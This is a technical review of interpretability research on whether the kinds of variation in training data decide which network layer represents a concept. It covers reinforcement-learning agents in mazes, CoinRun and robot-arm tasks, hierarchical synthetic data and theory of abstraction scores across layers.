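In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent with 15 convolutional layers that searches mazes for a piece of cheese. About halfway through the network, in the second of its three main blocks, they found that 11 of the 128 channels were devoted to the cheese and were active at its position.

Researchers tested whether the agent used these 11 channels by replacing their activations with those from another maze. The agent's preferred move at a key junction changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the agent to a chosen spot. Moving the cheese itself redirected the agent better than editing all 11 channels did, so other parts of the network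 must also track the cheese.

The agent had trained on 100,000 mazes whose walls varied a great deal, but the cheese's position varied only a little, always within the five-by-five square at the top right. Mini and colleagues picked out the cheese channels by eye at a single point halfway through the network, so their finding doesn't show where in the network the cheese is most readable.

This agent was one of 15 trained with cheese regions of different sizes, from a single corner square to a 15-by-15 area. Mini and colleagues compared the behavior of all 15 but focused their internal analysis mostly on the five-by-five agent. Looking for cheese channels in every agent would show whether an object has to move around during training for a readable feature to form, and whether more movement shifts that feature to another layer. However, the agents differ in how much the cheese moved, not in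 the level at which their training data varied.

A separate analysis of the same agent, *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, found channels for directions in the last convolutional layer. When the cheese was in its usual region, high activity in channel 121 meant the way to it was almost certainly up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went up in about 95 percent of the mazes where the channel was highly active, but usually missed the cheese. With the cheese at the bottom right, switching the channel off raised the agent's success rate from 40 to 52 percent.

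This network therefore represented objects in earlier layers than directions, as in Heist. An agent has to locate its target before it can choose a route, so this order could arise regardless of what varied in the training data.

The Heist researchers suggested that agents with several goals may share channels between them, while agents with one goal may not. But an agent that handles several objects does not always share channels. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026) describes separate channels for different directions of push in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to marked squares.

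### When the coin moves

Researchers trained agents on ordinary CoinRun, where the coin is always at the end of the level, and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged obstacles and enemies, but unless they happened to bump into the coin, they ran past it to the end. The agent from the 2020 study did the same.

The training levels varied greatly in layout, but the coin was always at the end. However many such levels an agent trains on, it gets no evidence of whether the reward comes from the coin or from reaching the end. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels, the agents missed it and ran to the end only about a third as often as agents trained with the coin always at the end.

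The same problem can arise between levels of abstraction. In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow gem placed anywhere in a maze, then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. The agent almost always chose the star. The gem's position had varied during training, but its colour and shape had always appeared together, and the agent followed the colour.

The diversity hypothesis is about variation at a level, but these agents needed examples where one concept was present without another. Such examples also matter for finding a concept's peak layer, because on ordinary CoinRun levels a probe for "there is a coin here" could succeed by detecting the wall at the end. Its accuracy might then peak at the layer that best represents the wall instead of the coin.

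The researchers also applied the 2020 interpretability tools to levels with moved coins. Coins generally no longer raised the agent's estimate of future reward, while approaching the far wall raised it sharply. The clear coin feature also disappeared. Several features responded to images with coins, but they also responded to buzzsaws or coloured ground.

Jacob Hilton, who worked on the 2020 study, agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level. He had several reservations about the analysis of its features:

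- The moved-coin test used a slightly different version of CoinRun from the one on which the 2020 agent had trained. It lacked the squares in the corner that show speed, so the test was further from training than the researchers had realised.
- They used the moved-coin levels both to choose the features and to measure their effect. The coin feature might still exist but have too little effect to be among those chosen. Choosing features on ordinary levels and measuring them on the new ones would test this.
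- A smaller effect could mean that the early layers respond less to a moved coin, or that the later layers give the same response less weight. Hilton expected a mixture of both.
- The images that activate a feature most strongly can mislead. A feature that gives coins only a little weight might still have coins in most of its top images.

Hilton's third point is the most relevant to which layer holds a concept. If the early layers still detect a moved coin but the later layers do not use that information, the coin feature is still in its original layer and only its use has changed. Comparing the feature's activations on ordinary levels and on levels with a moved coin would help to settle this. The published results show that training on varied layouts does not guarantee that the agent will learn a feature and use it as expected, but they do not show whether any feature changed layer.

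### Robot arms in randomised scenes

Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, changed what varied in training and compared the networks' layers. They trained two simulated robot arms, Fetch and Jaco, to reach a red ball. Some agents trained in a scene that always looked the same. For others, the colours and textures of everything except the ball changed at every step. This variation is low-level nuisance variation, because the colour of the table does not affect where the arm should go.

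The networks had two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer and a memory layer, which carries information from one step to the next. Dai and colleagues measured how thoroughly each layer's activations mixed together across different visual test conditions, such as dim light or an extra blue ball. A higher score means the layer is more invariant to these changes. In the table, the first number in each pair is for the agent trained without randomisation and the second is for the agent trained with it.

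| Robot and inputs | First convolutional | Second convolutional | Fully connected | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch, camera only | 0.11 → 0.23 | 0.30 → 0.38 | 0.56 → 0.62 | 0.68 → 0.92 |
| Fetch, camera and joint positions | 0.12 → 0.24 | 0.30 → 0.41 | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.45 → 1.15 |
| Jaco, camera only | 0.14 → 0.41 | 0.29 → 0.37 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.68 → 0.73 |
| Jaco, camera and joint positions | 0.11 → 0.65 | 0.08 → 0.56 | 0.43 → 1.21 | 0.66 → 1.37 |

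Randomisation raised the score in every layer of every pair, and at least doubled it in the first. But the memory layer had the highest score, or tied for it, both with and without randomisation. If "holding" a concept means being invariant to everything else, this counts against the location claim, because the variation changed how invariant the layers were but not which was most invariant. The evidence is modest because the scores come from two-dimensional maps of the activations, which can distort distances, and because the network has only four layers before its output, so the highest score had few other layers to move to.

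Agents trained with randomisation relied more on memory. When Dai and colleagues held the memory layer's state constant, success fell by at most 8 percentage points in agents trained without randomisation, but by 16 to 33 points in those trained with it. Variation in the training data can therefore change which layers an agent depends on, although this experiment did not identify any concept that moved between layers.

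The first layer's filters also changed, from simple and colourful without randomisation to more like edge detectors with it. In Fetch, the second layer picked out the ball's red colour in both cases, but the filters had more structure after randomisation. More variety in low-level detail seems to have produced richer low-level features, unlike in CoinRun, where new sprites made no visible difference.

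The demands of the task may explain the contrast. When any surface can turn red, colour alone no longer identifies the ball, much as the end of the level no longer identifies the coin's location once the coin is moved. Adding a red cube to the scene cut the success rate of the two Jaco agents trained without randomisation from more than 99 percent to about 27 percent, but hardly affected the agents trained with it. This fits the CoinRun study's suggestion that researchers should judge variety against what the task requires.

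### Which training level is this?

The identity of a training level is a concept that is useful to an agent only for memorising what worked on that level. Garcin, Guo and colleagues measured how well a linear classifier could recover it from the layer that an agent's policy and value function share (*How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning*, 2023). They trained agents on 200 levels of each of 16 games and varied how often each level came up. Favouring levels where the agent's value estimates were still poor reduced the information about level identity in the shared layer. Across games and methods, agents with less of this information tended to have a smaller gap between their performance on training levels and on new ones.

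Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a related bound:

gap ≤ √(2*D*² · *I*(*Z*; *L*) / *n*).

Here *n* is the number of training levels, *I*(*Z*; *L*) is the information the policy's activations carry about which level the agent is in, and *D* is a constant that limits the size of the expected reward. If the number of levels quadruples and the information stays the same, the bound halves.

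They also compared agents that have separate networks for the policy (the actor) and the value function (the critic) with agents in which the two share most of their layers. Separate networks reduced the actor's information about level identity by 20 percent and raised the critic's by 35 percent. The next move often depends only on what is nearby, but an accurate estimate of future reward depends on the rest of the level. The CoinRun researchers chose features by their effect on the value function, so their method may have favoured level-specific features.

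More variety did not always change this measure. Garcin and colleagues found that data augmentation improved scores on both training and new levels but made little difference to the information about level identity. Both studies measured only the output of the layers that process the image. Their results are evidence about whether memorised information is present, which is closer to the existence claim, but cannot show whether it moves between layers.

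### Agents trained on fixed Atari games

Atari games, by contrast, have no generator that builds a new layout for each attempt, so an agent may learn a general skill or memorise the course. *Procgen Benchmark* reports that agents trained on levels in a fixed order became competent at the first several levels in most games, but their performance when the order was random showed that they had learned almost no general skill.

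Even so, an Atari agent can learn features that correspond to recognizable objects. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) examined agents for 55 games, all with three convolutional layers. In an agent that plays Seaquest, a unit in the third layer detects submarines. First-layer units in the agents detected edges, the borders of the screen and blinking objects. The edge detectors were less crisp than those in networks trained on photographs, perhaps because Atari games look simpler.

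The submarine detector is not a clear counterexample to the diversity hypothesis, because the submarines' positions vary during play even if the scene does not. Such and colleagues found no comparable unit in agents trained by evolutionary algorithms, which improve a network by trying random changes to its weights. The game and basic network design were the same, so the training method may matter too. But the evolved agents also stayed near the seabed until they ran out of oxygen, so they saw a narrower range of situations.

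Fixed scenes also make it hard to tell whether a network has learned a concept or only responds to similar pixels. *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal, 2024) raised this objection to earlier work on Atari and used games with generated levels instead. Its agents grouped moments by what was happening, even when the scenery differed, and 15 human raters mostly agreed that the groups made sense. However, the agents had an additional component that pulled similar activations together during training, and without it a CoinRun agent's activations formed no clear groups. The result therefore gives only limited support to the existence claim, and the study didn't compare layers.

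The submarine detector was in the last convolutional layer of its network, whereas CoinRun's object features were in the middle one. One possible reason is how much of the screen a unit covers. With the usual step sizes for the Atari design, a third-layer unit covers 36 of the screen's 84 pixels in width, or 43 percent. A unit in CoinRun's layer 2b covers 24 of 64, or 38 percent. Two agents are too few to establish a rule, but in both, the object detectors appeared where units cover about 40 percent of the screen's width, even though only one of the games had generated levels.

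## Do layers follow levels that are built into the data by hand?

No one can say exactly how many levels of abstraction a game or a photograph has, or how much it varies at each level. Some researchers therefore build artificial data in which they choose both. Networks trained on such data tend to represent low levels in early layers and high levels in late ones, but the network's depth, its connections and the format of its input account for much of this pattern. None of the experiments described here changed the variation at one level alone and checked whether a concept moved to another layer.

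### A task with known levels

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Random Hierarchy Model, which generates classification tasks. A class label expands into a small group of high-level features, each of those expands into a group of lower-level features, and so on down to the bottom level, which is the network's input. Every label and every feature has *m* interchangeable groups that it can expand into, like synonyms. No group belongs to two different features, so the input fully determines the label and all the features above it.

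The table gives invented rules for a small case with two labels, three levels, groups of two and *m* = 3. In the real model, a computer picks the rules at random and keeps them fixed for the whole task.

| Symbol | Level | Pairs it can expand into |
|---|---|---|
| Label 1 | label | PQ, PR, QP |
| Label 2 | label | RR, QR, RQ |
| P | 3 | DE, DD, FD |
| Q | 3 | DF, EF, FF |
| R | 3 | ED, EE, FE |
| D | 2 | ab, ac, cb |
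| E | 2 | aa, ba, ca |
| F | 2 | bb, bc, cc |

One input with label 1 arises as follows.

1. Label 1 expands into PR.
2. P expands into DE and R into ED, which gives DEED.
3. The four letters expand into ab, ca, ba and cb, which gives abcabacb.

The network receives only the eight small letters and has to output the label.

Generating an input takes seven choices with three options each: one for the label, two at level 3 and four at level 2. Each label therefore has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible inputs, and the two labels together have 4,374. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks need only about *n* × *m*ᴸ training examples, where *n* is the number of labels and *L* the number of levels. Here that is 2 × 3³ = 54, which is only a rough guide because the formula holds for large *m*. With eight labels and *m* = 8, the formula gives 4,096 examples out of about 16.8 million possible inputs. Networks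 with a single hidden layer needed a sizeable share of all the possible inputs.

Deep networks can learn from so few examples because interchangeable pairs have the same statistical relationship with the label. Under the rules above, an input that begins with ab, ac or cb has label 1 five times in six, because all three pairs stand for D. For inputs that begin with aa, ba or ca, it is one time in six. Training can group the pairs by these frequencies before the network has any representation of level 3. It requires roughly enough examples for the differences between groups to be distinguishable from chance.

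When Cagnetta and colleagues removed these correlations by making every pair equally common with every label, deep networks performed close to chance even after training on more than 90 percent of the possible inputs, particularly when each level had more than two symbols. The data still varied at every level, and that variation still determined the label. This counts against a simple reading of the "if" part of the diversity hypothesis, because even task-relevant variation may produce no features if it has no simple statistical relationship to the labels.

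### Swapping interchangeable groups

To find out what each layer represents, Cagnetta and colleagues swapped groups that mean the same thing and measured how much the activations changed. The sensitivity of layer *k* to swaps at level *l* is

*S*(*k*, *l*) = ⟨‖*f*ₖ(*x*) − *f*ₖ(*x*′)‖²⟩ / ⟨‖*f*ₖ(*x*) − *f*ₖ(*y*)‖²⟩.

*f*ₖ(*x*) is the activations of layer *k* on input *x*, and *x*′ is the same input with every group at level *l* swapped for another version with the same meaning. *y* is an unrelated input, and the angle brackets mean an average over many inputs. If the squared distance between the activations averages 3 for a swap and 60 for an unrelated input, the sensitivity is 0.05. A value near 0 means the layer is nearly invariant to the swap, and a value near 1 means the swap changes the activations about as much as replacing the whole input does.

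In convolutional networks trained on enough examples, invariance to level-*l* swaps appeared from layer *l* + 1 onwards. For data with three levels, this means that invariance to swaps at levels 1, 2 and 3 appears from layers 2, 3 and 4 onwards, respectively.

| Swaps at | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | sensitive | invariant | invariant | invariant |
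| Level 2 | sensitive | sensitive | invariant | invariant |
| Level 3 | sensitive | sensitive | sensitive | invariant |

A level-1 swap might turn abcabacb into acaacaab. Four of the eight letters change, but both strings stand for DEED. Layer 2 responds to them in nearly the same way, while still responding differently to DEED and FDFE. It discards which version of D is present and keeps the fact that D is present, so removing the variation at one level leaves a clean representation of the level above. Layer 3 repeats the step, discarding whether P appeared as DE, DD or FD and keeping P.

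The choice of version is nuisance variation, since it never changes the label. The clean feature is therefore one level above the variation that the layer removes, whereas the diversity hypothesis pairs features with variation at their own level. The data needs both kinds of variation, because if E or F never appeared in place of D, representing D would not help the network predict the label. Sensitivity measures only invariance, one of the four senses of "hold", so a layer could pass this test for D while spreading D over hundreds of units that no person could interpret.

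All the layers became invariant at about the same training-set size, which was also the size at which the network's errors fell. The higher levels did not need a larger training set than the low ones, because once a network can represent level-2 features, the remaining task has one level fewer and needs less data. In the small example, the estimate falls from 54 examples to 18, so a training set large enough for the first step is more than large enough for the rest.

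### How much the network's design fixes in advance

The structure of the convolutional networks in these experiments closely matched that of the data. Each filter covered exactly one group, the filters did not overlap, and the network had one nonlinear layer for each level. In the small example, a unit in layer 1 would receive input from two letters, a unit in layer 2 from four, and a unit in layer 3 from all eight. Since P spans four letters, no unit in layer 1 could represent it, regardless of the data. The design therefore determines the earliest layer that can represent each feature.

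Variety also does little to explain why invariance starts at layer *l* + 1 rather than layer *l*. A unit in layer 1 adds a weight for the left letter to a weight for the right letter. If the totals for ab, ac and cb, the three versions of D, are equal, the total for cc must be the same, even though cc stands for F. No unit in layer 1 can therefore respond equally to all three versions of D without also responding to cc. Doing so requires combining several such units in a second layer.

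Cagnetta and colleagues also trained a simplified network on a single group of letters, and gave it each possible pair as a separate symbol. The first layer could then already become invariant to level-1 swaps. The concept moved one layer earlier, although the rules and the amount of variation were the same and only the input format and the network had changed.

Matched filters make a level-by-level representation possible, but the network still has to learn it during training. In a mathematical limit where training can only reweight fixed features, networks with the same matched design made many errors even when the training set contained nearly all possible inputs.

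Fully connected networks are a better test, because every unit in the first layer receives the whole input. Cagnetta and colleagues found that these networks also learned the task, though they needed about eight times as many examples when the data had three levels of pairs. Networks with six layers had about the same errors as networks with three. Cagnetta and colleagues published no layer-by-layer sensitivities for these networks, so it is unclear whether the six-layer networks used three layers for the three levels or spread the computation across all six.

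Tomasini and Wyart (2024), in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, found that layer 2 of fully connected networks lost its sensitivity to level-1 swaps at about the training-set size the networks needed to learn the task. This first step therefore doesn't require local filters. But these networks had only two or three hidden layers, the same as the number of levels in the data, so there were few other layers where the invariance could have appeared.

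Tomasini and Wyart also placed blanks around the informative features at every level, so that a feature could shift position without changing the label, much as a dog's ear can move slightly in a photograph. Layers lost their sensitivity to shifts at level *l* starting at layer *l* + 1, just as they did for swaps. Adding more blanks did not change this pattern, but the networks needed more examples. For convolutional networks, the number of examples needed grew with the square of the number of positions a feature could occupy.

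The extra variation made the task harder to learn without moving the invariance to a different layer, which is weak evidence against the location claim. It is weak because the blanks increased variation at all levels together. Tomasini and Wyart also enlarged the filters to fit the blanks, which again fixed the earliest layer that could hold each feature.

They tried the same data on VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet, standard image networks whose designs did not match the data's levels. They measured sensitivity only to level-1 changes, at three depths. All of these networks had low sensitivity by 80 percent of the way through, which is about layer 14 in an 18-layer network. Three depths are too few to show where the invariance began, or whether the rule of one layer per level holds in a network with many more layers than levels. There is no equivalent test on real photographs yet because, as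 Tomasini and Wyart point out, researchers lack a method for swapping the interchangeable parts of an image.

*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) proves that a network can learn the task efficiently one layer at a time, with each layer merging the interchangeable groups of one level. The training procedure assigns levels to layers, so the proof does not show which layer would learn each level under ordinary training.

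### When levels appear one after another

Whether a network learns all levels together depends on its task. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of data but trained networks to predict the last symbol of a sequence from the others. These networks learned the levels in stages, from the bottom up. In the first stage, the last layer of a transformer responded only to the symbol just before the missing one. As training continued, it began to respond to hidden symbols higher in the tree, and at each stage it then became insensitive to which version of those symbols was present.

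The last layer thus represented higher levels as training went on, although the network's design and the variation in the data stayed the same. *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025) reports a similar pattern in networks that learn to generate data by removing noise. As the training set grew, their internal representations became insensitive to swaps at higher and higher levels.

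These results complicate any comparison between two training sets. If one set is harder to learn, its network may be at an earlier stage of learning, and that alone may make a concept seem to be in a different layer.

The network's design affects the speed of these stages. A transformer can draw on any position in the sequence from its first layer, so it has to learn which symbols belong together. A matched convolutional network has this grouping built in and applies the same filter at every position. According to the theory, a transformer needs about *m*^(2*l*+1) examples to uncover *l* levels, times a factor that depends on the vocabulary, while a convolutional network needs *m*^(*l*+2) times the same factor. For *m* = 4 and three levels, the transformer needs 16 times as much data. The measured learning curves agreed with both formulas. Networks with local filters that differed from place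 to place learned as fast as the convolutional networks at first, then only as fast as the transformers, which suggests that most of the advantage comes from reusing filters.

### Removing the upper levels

Transformers are better for testing whether layers match levels, because their design does not force a match. In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) trained them on sequences of 16 symbols, generated from a single root symbol through four rounds in which every symbol produces a pair. A parameter *k* controls how much of the upper tree they filter out, and is unrelated to the layer number in *S*(*k*, *l*).

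With *k* = 0, the tree is complete. With *k* = 2, the four symbols that the first two rounds of branching would produce are instead drawn separately. Each still depends on the root, with the same probabilities as in the complete tree, but no longer on its neighbours. The last two rounds work as before, so the sequence consists of four blocks of four symbols, linked only through the root.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on each version to fill in a hidden symbol from the other 15. They then examined the attention maps, which show how much each position draws on every other position in a given layer. They also trained probes on the last layer to recover each symbol's ancestors in the tree.

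| *k* | Symbols per linked block | Attention maps | Highest ancestor that probes recovered accurately from the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | blocks of increasing size over successive layers | the root, four steps up |
| 1 | 8 | much the same as for *k* = 0 | three steps up |
| 2 | 4 | blocks of about four | two steps up |
| 3 | 2 | nearest neighbours | one step up |
| 4 | 1 | nearly uniform | none |

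The probes used test sequences from the complete tree, so the higher ancestors were present in the test data. Networks trained without the upper branching did not represent these ancestors accurately. This supports a version of the existence claim, in which a network represents a level only if that level has structure in the training data. It is not quite a result about variation, because the filter removes the dependence between symbols at the filtered levels, but the symbols still vary. For a given root, they can even occur in combinations that the complete tree rules out.

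For the complete tree, Garnier-Brun and colleagues also probed every layer. Probes on layer 1 accurately predicted ancestors one step up, probes on layer 2 predicted those up to two steps up, and so on, with accuracy falling for higher ancestors. The probes were small networks with a hidden layer, which could have computed some of the answer. But the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the same data for every layer, so the differences between layers must come mostly from the transformer.

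This is the clearest case of layers following levels without local filters to force them, but the researchers had chosen four layers to match the four rounds of branching. They also tried shallower networks on a related task, identifying the root. Three layers did nearly as well as four, and only the one-layer network needed far more data. In a three-layer network, at least one layer, or the final step that reads out the answer, must handle more than one level. The data was the same, so here the depth of the network changed how levels and layers matched up.

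Filtering has the opposite effect, leaving the network with more layers than the data has levels. When *k* was high, most of the attention layers looked unused, and the progression from small blocks to large ones was harder to see. The remaining levels do not seem to be spread evenly over the four layers. The researchers probed only the last layer of networks trained on filtered data, so their results cannot show whether the ancestor one step up remained in layer 1 after the upper levels disappeared. Checking this would have been a direct test of location.

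### Grammars with more realistic sentences

In the data described so far, every group has the same size and every position has a fixed place in the tree. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) used artificial grammars with seven levels, in which each symbol expands into two or three others. The strings could be up to 729 symbols long, and a short stretch could often fit several parts of the tree. Allen-Zhu and Li trained 12-layer transformers to predict the next symbol, then used linear probes to recover the hidden symbols at five levels of the tree.

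The table shows the percent accuracy of probes on the last layer for the hardest of the main grammars. Rotary encoding is a newer way to encode each symbol's position in a transformer's input. DeBERTa is a design that learns by filling in hidden symbols using the symbols on both sides.

| Network | Closest to the input | Second | Third | Fourth | Closest to the root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |
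| GPT with rotary encoding | 100 | 97.7 | 95.2 | 93.3 | 94.2 |
| DeBERTa | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| Untrained GPT | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

By this measure, the last layer of the trained GPT models holds every level at once, whereas the late layers of the classifiers in the Random Hierarchy Model discard low-level detail. A classifier only has to output the label, but predicting the next symbol requires both local and wider structure. DeBERTa's lower accuracy near the root also suggests that the training task matters, because a network can often fill in a hidden symbol from a few neighbours on each side.

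Allen-Zhu and Li found that information about the tree emerged gradually and hierarchically from layer to layer. This agrees with the other studies on the order of levels, but 12 layers cannot match seven levels one to one. Such findings describe only the finished network. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) points out that this line of work did not address how training discovers the solution or how much data it needs.

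In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li added variation at the bottom of the tree by turning each bottom-level symbol into a bag of interchangeable tokens, from which the generator picked one at random. The transformers recorded which bag a token belonged to in the token embeddings, the numbers that stand for each token before the first layer. In the Random Hierarchy Model, ignoring the choice between interchangeable pairs took two layers. Both are nuisance variation at the lowest level, but a table of embeddings can give similar numbers to any set of single tokens, while recognising a pair requires combining two positions. Where the network held the concept seems to have depended on how much computation the concept required.

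### Different amounts of variation at each level

Two studies come closer to varying the levels separately. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) changed the Random Hierarchy Model so that some versions of a feature were common and most were rare, as with words in a language. The networks' errors on classification tasks then fell gradually as the training set grew, instead of dropping suddenly at one size. This result is about how much data a network needs, not which layer represents what.

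Allen-Zhu and Li's grammars differ in how many distinct symbols they have at each level. The hard ones have three at every level below the root. One of the easier grammars has 3, 9, 27, 81, 27 and 9 symbols from top to bottom, and another has 3, 9, 27, 27, 9 and 4. These two have equal variety at the upper levels but not at the lower ones, so comparing them comes close to testing the location claim. But probes on the last layer scored at least 99.8 percent for both grammars at every level tested, which is too close to perfect to show a difference. Comparing earlier layers would be more informative, though the two grammars also have different rules.

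The Random Hierarchy Model would allow a cleaner experiment, because the number of interchangeable versions of each feature can differ from level to level. One training set could have eight versions at level 1 and two at level 2, and the other could have the reverse. A researcher could train the same network on each set and find the first layer that is unaffected by swapping versions at each level. A transformer or a fully connected network with several spare layers would suit this test, because the concepts could form in different layers. In a convolutional network matched to the hierarchy, the filters would determine in advance the earliest layer where each concept could form. Both networks would also need to reach the same accuracy before the comparison, because a difference in how much they had learned could look like a difference in where they hold the concepts.

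## What does theory predict about data, depth and concepts?

Most mathematical results on this subject predict whether a network will form a clean representation of a concept, or how soon. Only Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, predict how the representation changes from layer to layer. In the simplified networks they can solve exactly, the data determines how cleanly the first and last layers represent a concept, and the cleanness changes steadily across the layers between them. Such a network can't represent a concept most cleanly in a middle layer, where the CoinRun agent's readable object features were.

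### The abstraction score

Yang and colleagues ask whether a network represents a concept in the same way in different contexts. Their example has four classes of image: red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. Take a layer's average activations for red squares and subtract its average for red circles. The result, *r*, is the direction that stands for shape among red objects. The same subtraction among blue objects gives *b*. The abstraction score is the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

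α = (*r* · *b*) / (‖*r*‖ ‖*b*‖).

A score of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they are opposite. "Abstraction" in this sense doesn't depend on whether a property is low-level or high-level. For example, colour is a low-level property, but a network that represents it identically in squares and circles has a score of 1 for colour.

The score matters because it governs whether a probe works outside the context in which it was trained. Suppose a researcher trains a shape probe on red objects only, then uses it on blue ones, with its cutoff reset to halfway between the blue averages. If the blue examples follow a bell curve with spread σ along the probe's direction, the error rate is approximately

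Φ(−α‖*b*‖ / 2σ),

where Φ(*t*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *t*. If ‖*b*‖ / 2σ is 2, the probe gets about 2 percent of blue objects wrong when α is 1, 16 percent when α is 0.5, and 50 percent, no better than guessing, when α is 0.

An ordinary test of probe accuracy can miss this problem. *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks* (Wang, Johnston and Fusi, 2025) gives an example in which the four class averages are at the corners of a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four equal faces. A probe trained on all four classes can separate squares from circles perfectly. But *r* and *b* are opposite edges of the pyramid and so are perpendicular, which means a probe trained only on red objects would fail on blue ones.

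### Where the final score comes from

Code shape as *s* = +1 for squares and −1 for circles, and colour as *c* = +1 for red and −1 for blue. Any vector that depends only on shape and colour is then a sum of four parts:

*v* = *v*₀ + *s* *v*₁ + *c* *v*₂ + *sc* *v*₃.

The first part is constant, the second depends on shape and the third on colour. The fourth is an interaction, which separates red squares and blue circles from the other two classes. The shape direction is 2(*v*₁ + *v*₃) among red objects and 2(*v*₁ − *v*₃) among blue ones, so only the interaction can make the two differ. If *v*₁ and *v*₃ are perpendicular, as Yang and colleagues assume, the score is

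α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), where ν = ‖*v*₃‖² / ‖*v*₁‖².

They treat the interaction as noise, so ν is a noise ratio. The raw inputs have a noise ratio too, and so do the targets, which are the outputs that the network learns to produce. Call these ratios *p* for the inputs and *q* for the targets. For a linear network with one hidden layer, Yang and colleagues proved that training ends at

α = (1 − √(*pq*)) / (1 + √(*pq*)).

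If the inputs have a score of 0.2 and the targets 0.9, then *p* is 0.67 and *q* is 0.053. The square root of their product is 0.19, which gives the hidden layer a final score of 0.68. If either ratio is zero, the final score is 1. In ordinary classification, *q* is zero when the network has one yes-or-no output for shape and another for colour, because those targets contain no interaction. When a network predicts the next word of a text, the targets may contain an interaction, so the final score may be below 1.

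This law does not include differences between examples of the same class. If the red squares vary more in size or position but the class averages keep the same geometry, the final score does not change. This nuisance variation can still make a probe less accurate by increasing σ.

### How the score changes with depth

For a linear network with *L* hidden layers, let α(0) be the input score, α(*k*) the score at layer *k*, and τ the target score. Yang and colleagues assume that every layer amplifies a given part of the signal by the same factor. They then derive

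arctanh α(*k*) = (1 − *k*/*L*) arctanh α(0) + (*k*/*L*) arctanh α(*L*).

After training, the last hidden layer satisfies

arctanh α(*L*) = [arctanh α(0) + *L* arctanh τ] / (*L* + 1).

Arctanh stretches the scale near 1, where small gains in the score are hard to achieve. The rule is simpler in terms of noise ratios, because each layer multiplies the ratio by the same number. That number is about 0.70 for an input score of 0.2, a target score of 0.9 and six hidden layers.

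| Position | Noise ratio | Abstraction score |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Layer 1 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Layer 2 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Layer 3 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Layer 4 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| Layer 5 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Layer 6 | 0.08 | 0.86 |
| Target | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Adding layers brings the last layer closer to the target, so its score is 0.86 here, up from 0.68 with a single hidden layer.

The score can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay level. If the inputs had the higher score, the score would fall with depth and be highest in the first hidden layer. Changing the data can therefore move the peak from one end of the network to the other, but never to the middle.

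However, data can affect location in a subtler way. Suppose a different training set raises the input score from 0.2 to 0.6 and leaves the targets unchanged. Layer 6 still has the highest score, now 0.88, but the first layer to exceed 0.7 is layer 2 instead of layer 4. The theory is therefore consistent with one version of the location claim, in which data determines how early a concept becomes usable across contexts.

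The theory has two gaps that matter for the diversity hypothesis. It doesn't distinguish levels of abstraction, since shape and colour enter the equations in the same way, so it can't predict what happens when variation moves from one level to another. It also assumes that the correct output depends directly on the concept, so it doesn't cover concepts that the network needs partway through a computation and can then discard. For example, the object that the Heist agent is currently targeting matters only as a step towards choosing a move, and a probe recovered it best from a middle layer.

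### What changes with ReLU units

Most networks used in practice apply a nonlinear function after each linear step. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Yang and colleagues extended their theory to networks with one very wide hidden layer of ReLU units, and found two differences.

First, ReLU and erf, an S-shaped function, never raise a positive abstraction score and usually lower it. A layer's score can therefore depend on whether a researcher records the activations before or after the nonlinear step.

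Second, the inputs matter more and the targets less than in a linear network, where noiseless targets guarantee a perfect final score. With ReLU, if shape and colour are equally strong, noiseless targets guarantee a perfect score only when the interaction in the inputs is no stronger than the shape signal. By the published formula, the score falls to 0 when the interaction is about 3.5 times as strong as shape and approaches −1 as the interaction grows further. With erf, the final score stays close to the linear prediction when the function is nearly straight over the range in use.

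Variation in the inputs may therefore have more influence in practical networks than the linear theory suggests. But Yang and colleagues give no law for deep ReLU networks. Each ReLU step can lower the score and the next set of weights can raise it, so their results do not rule out a peak in the middle of such a network.

### Tests on image and language models

Yang and colleagues trained small image networks on pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres. The object's size and orientation and the colours of the floor and walls varied at random. The networks had two, four, six or eight blocks of layers, and each depth was trained with 20 random seeds. The final score in the last block was higher in deeper networks, and within the eight-block networks it increased from block to block. Both results agree with the linear theory, although these networks use nonlinear ReLU activations.

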